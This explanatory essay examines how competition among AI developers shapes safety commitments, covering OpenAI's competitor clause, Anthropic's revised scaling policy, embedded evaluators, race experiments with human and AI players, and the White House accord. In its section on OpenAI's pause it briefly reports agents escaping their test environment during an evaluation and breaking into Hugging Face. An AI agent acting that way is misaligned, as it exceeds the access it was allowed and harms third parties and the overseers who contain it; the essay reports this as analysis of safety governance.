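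The case for relaxing safeguards when a rival releases a model without them depends on what share of attackers would switch successfully, which is similar to a diversion ratio. Suppose 1,000 people a year ask OpenAI's model for help with a biological weapon and its safeguards stop them all. If a rival then releases an equally capable model with no safeguards and all 1,000 switch to it, OpenAI's safeguards no longer prevent anything and only inconvenience legitimate biologists. But if only 400 know about the rival's model and can get it to work, OpenAI's safeguards still stop the other 600. OpenAI would need to know roughly what this share is, and it has a strong commercial incentive to overestimate it.

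OpenAI's clause gives entrants a way to weaken incumbents' safety without winning any customers. An open-weight release by a small company could be enough, since users can often remove the safeguards from a model they run themselves. The least careful frontier developer can therefore lower the standard for the rest, but only to a point. OpenAI has to stay above that developer's level of safety, so its own standard could not keep falling even if other developers adopted the same rule.

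### Anthropic's abandoned pause

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a requirement to pause training. The original policy had set safeguards for each level of capability and, as quoted by PC Gamer, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it fell short of them. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

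Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this hasn't happened yet. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost quoted a statement the company gave to Business Insider, which cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Incumbents rarely say so openly that their rivals led them to relax a safety rule.

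Competition wasn't the only reason. In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) says that its tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but the tests aren't good enough to prove that it is high. Anthropic also says that governments have been slow to act, and that it might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone, citing RAND's judgement that the highest standard of security for model weights is "currently not possible".

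A developer with no rivals would also have faced the uncertain tests and the impossible security standard, but it could have waited, as the old policy required. Competition seems to have mattered mostly by making waiting too great a disadvantage.

An appendix to the new policy describes when Anthropic will still delay a model. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will try hard to match it but won't necessarily delay. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay if it is in a close race and even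 one of the other developers is careless.

Entry makes it more likely that at least one rival at the frontier cannot show that it is careful. Suppose each rival independently has an 80% chance of being able to show this. The chance that all of them can is 64% with two rivals and 33% with five. A commitment that applies when a developer has a clear lead also has less effect in a crowded market, where clear leads are rare.

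In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic is no longer committed to holding back potentially unsafe models if someone else releases one first. He also asks why any other developer should make a promise that Anthropic won't. The criticism is fair, but it concerns a change to a promise rather than to safety spending. Anthropic still commits to keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, or better ones, whatever its rivals do. It also took on new work, including a public risk report every three to six months and, for its most capable models, outside review of those reports. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. Version 3.4, from July 2026, still contains the policy's appendix on competitors.

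### Why rivals adopted safety policies

The spread of these policies is the main evidence for a race to the top. Anthropic published its first in September 2023. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework is dated 18 December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic also says that some companies have since adopted filters against biological weapons like its own. Adopting filters is stronger evidence than publishing a policy, because filters reduce a developer's sales.

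Governments also pressed developers to publish safety policies. Britain asked the leading developers to do so before its AI safety summit in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for severe risks before a third summit in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its framework that month, 17 months after Anthropic published its policy. That timing fits a response to the deadline better than an attempt to copy a rival.

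The three-month gap between Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's is stronger evidence that the first prompted the second, though Britain asked companies for their safety policies in between. OpenAI had announced a team to work on severe risks in October, a month after Anthropic's policy and days before Britain's summit. It could have been responding to either, and the dates alone don't show which.

The law later became a more obvious cause of developers' safety policies. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, its Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice. However, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, says that companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU. If so, a careful developer can influence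 its rivals even if none of them admires it, by showing that a practice is feasible, which leads a legislature to require it. Such a requirement also applies to entrants, which have no reputation to protect yet.

Conditions about competitors also spread from one company's safety policy to another's. OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, and Anthropic rewrote its policy ten months later. Nobody has shown that one company copied the other, but nobody has shown that for the original policies either. If the timing of the original policies counts as evidence of a race to the top, the timing of these changes should count as evidence of a race to the bottom.

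### A pause, and assessors inside the labs

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI halted some of its model development for two weeks, which the race models don't predict. Fortune (2026) described this as the company's first pause over safety. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Early evidence also suggested that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. According to Fortune, the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to stop at that level.

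OpenAI slowed development alone, while Anthropic led Epoch AI's index from June to September, which suggests that falling behind does not always lead a company to cut safety. The slowdown did little to set OpenAI back, though. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* describes it as targeted rather than a full freeze, and sixteen days after the announcement Astra was on sale and OpenAI was back in first place. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in, but the break-in very likely played some part.

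Anthropic and OpenAI both announced arrangements with outside assessors in the autumn. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, much the same access as its own employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

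OpenAI followed Anthropic in about a month, which looks like the race to the top at its fastest, but both companies also had other reasons to act. In September, before either announcement, Amodei had publicly called for evaluators inside the labs, and both companies had signed an agreement at the White House that included independent external audits. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* reports that the US Federal Trade Commission disclosed on 30 September that it was investigating how OpenAI, Anthropic and others contained their agents. METR was an obvious choice for both companies because it had already audited several of the incidents.

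The incidents are probably the main cause, because they gave the companies a reason to show that they were managing safety and regulators a reason to ask about it. Anthropic's example may explain why OpenAI chose assessors who work inside the company over a conventional audit. The arrangement costs a developer little money, and its main risk to the developer is an embarrassing report.

### Races in the laboratory

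Events at real companies have several causes, so some researchers use games whose rules they control. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired online volunteers as rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points right away: 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for choosing Safe.

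Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so the average was nine rounds. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players won 50 each. But a winner could suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Losers faced no such risk, however often they had chosen Unsafe.

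The table shows what a player could expect to earn in a nine-round race under these rules.

| Player's choices | Rival's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Unsafe once, then Safe | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Unsafe once, then Safe | Safe first, then copies the player's last choice | 59 | 56 | 54 |
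| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

A player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival that never responds wins the race at almost no risk. If the rival copies the choice, the player loses the advantage and would have done about as well, or better, by staying Safe. Against a rival that always chooses Unsafe, the player does better by doing the same, even when the maximum risk is 90%. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, each player is deterred from choosing Unsafe because the other can see the choice and respond.

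Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. The results supported neither of the researchers' two preregistered hypotheses. People chose Unsafe as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices. Judging by the test statistics, they chose Unsafe more often when the maximum risk was 10%, a condition that Fernández Domingos and Han added later, though one caption gives the opposite result.

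The findings about competition come from an analysis that the researchers hadn't planned. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's last move. If both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step further behind they were. This is the result in the paper's title, but it is fragile. Its p-value is 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold, and rises to 0.113 if the analysis leaves out each player's opening move. After a round in which both players chose Unsafe, the estimates point the other way, and the player in front was, if anything, more likely to choose Unsafe again. In the type of analysis that the researchers had preregistered, the effects of the rival's last move and of falling behind both narrowly miss the 0.05 threshold.

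The experiment can't show what happens when a rival appears, because every participant had exactly one rival. A version with one player or three would tell us more about entry. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the game has no counterpart to external safety. More than half of the participants came from South Africa or Poland. Participants played about nine rounds and had nothing like a board, a regulator or a reputation to consider.

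*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) repeated the game with AI models as the players. Over the first five rounds, human players chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The seven models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 22% and 33% of the time. Individual people varied widely, while most of the models each stayed within a narrow range.

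Pham and colleagues also tried races with three, four and five players, which comes closer to entry.

| Companies in the race | GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe | GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (first five rounds) | 17% | 54% |
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

The researchers warn against reading the GPT-5.4-nano results as an effect of adding a third company, because they ran the two-player races separately, and more players also meant a longer prompt and lower earnings per round. If everyone chooses Safe, each company earns 1 point a round with two players, a third of a point with three, and nothing with four, and loses 0.2 points with five. This decline models business stealing fairly well, but it means that the number of rivals and the reward for caution changed together.

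It is also unclear whether the models understood what they were doing. Pham and colleagues audited a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but didn't give the seven main models the same audit. The smaller model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but could update the state of the race only 22% of the time. Some of the main models were also sensitive to a sentence describing how much risk the company's executive liked. Changing it from the most cautious description to the boldest raised their rate of Unsafe choices by between 51 and 98 percentage points. The instructions a developer gives its agents may matter more than the competition they face.

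### Offers to slow down together

Several developers have informally offered to be more careful if their rivals are too, and Anthropic's appendix makes a formal version of that offer. By February 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators, Semafor reported. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

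A conditional offer commits a company to nothing until the others accept it, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do. The companies' lobbying is better evidence, but it is mixed. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. But OpenAI has since dropped its opposition to safety bills in California, AI Central reports. It has also asked the state to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training. That rule would bind both OpenAI and its rivals, so the request, like the leaders' calls for a slowdown, could reflect either a sincere offer or a wish to burden smaller rivals.

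The US government has been unenthusiastic about slowing AI development. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Axios, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". Developers make the same argument about rival companies.

On 29 September, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his preferred name for AI). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed that each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee everything (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They will also meet regularly to agree on standards.

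The accord has no binding terms on the speed of AI development. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* notes that it has no penalties or means of enforcement and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The signatories accept only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

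AI Central argues that the companies already do most of what the accord requires, so its terms are weaker than those they had publicly demanded. It also suspects that a law based on the accord would protect them from entrants. If a full set of audits and internal checks cost $20 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of it on them, while one with $40 million would spend half. This risk is real, but the accord currently costs entrants nothing because it doesn't apply to them. Neither Amazon, whose Ergo model arrived in December, nor any Chinese developer signed it. A company outside the accord could still start a race to the bottom, and the clauses that OpenAI and Anthropic have written would then let them respond.

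The companies also have to be careful about what they say to each other. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

Such agreements are rightly suspect under antitrust law, because they can raise sellers' profits at customers' expense. In the market from the first section, two identical sellers each sell 4 subscriptions at $4 and earn $16. If they agreed to sell 3 each, the price would rise to $6 and each would earn $18, and they could describe the cut as a precaution. A slowdown might protect the public, profits or both, and a court can't easily tell which. The people suing are customers, who would pay higher prices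 because of a delay, while most of the people it might protect have no subscription and no part in the case.

Public statements fall far short of a signed agreement, and the subscribers will have to show that there was one. The suit could still discourage the talks needed for a joint slowdown. Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for discussions about safety. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Altman has said that safety work need not wait for an exemption. That is true of testing, monitoring and audits, which a company can pay for on its own, but less true of a slowdown that each company will accept only if it knows the others have too.
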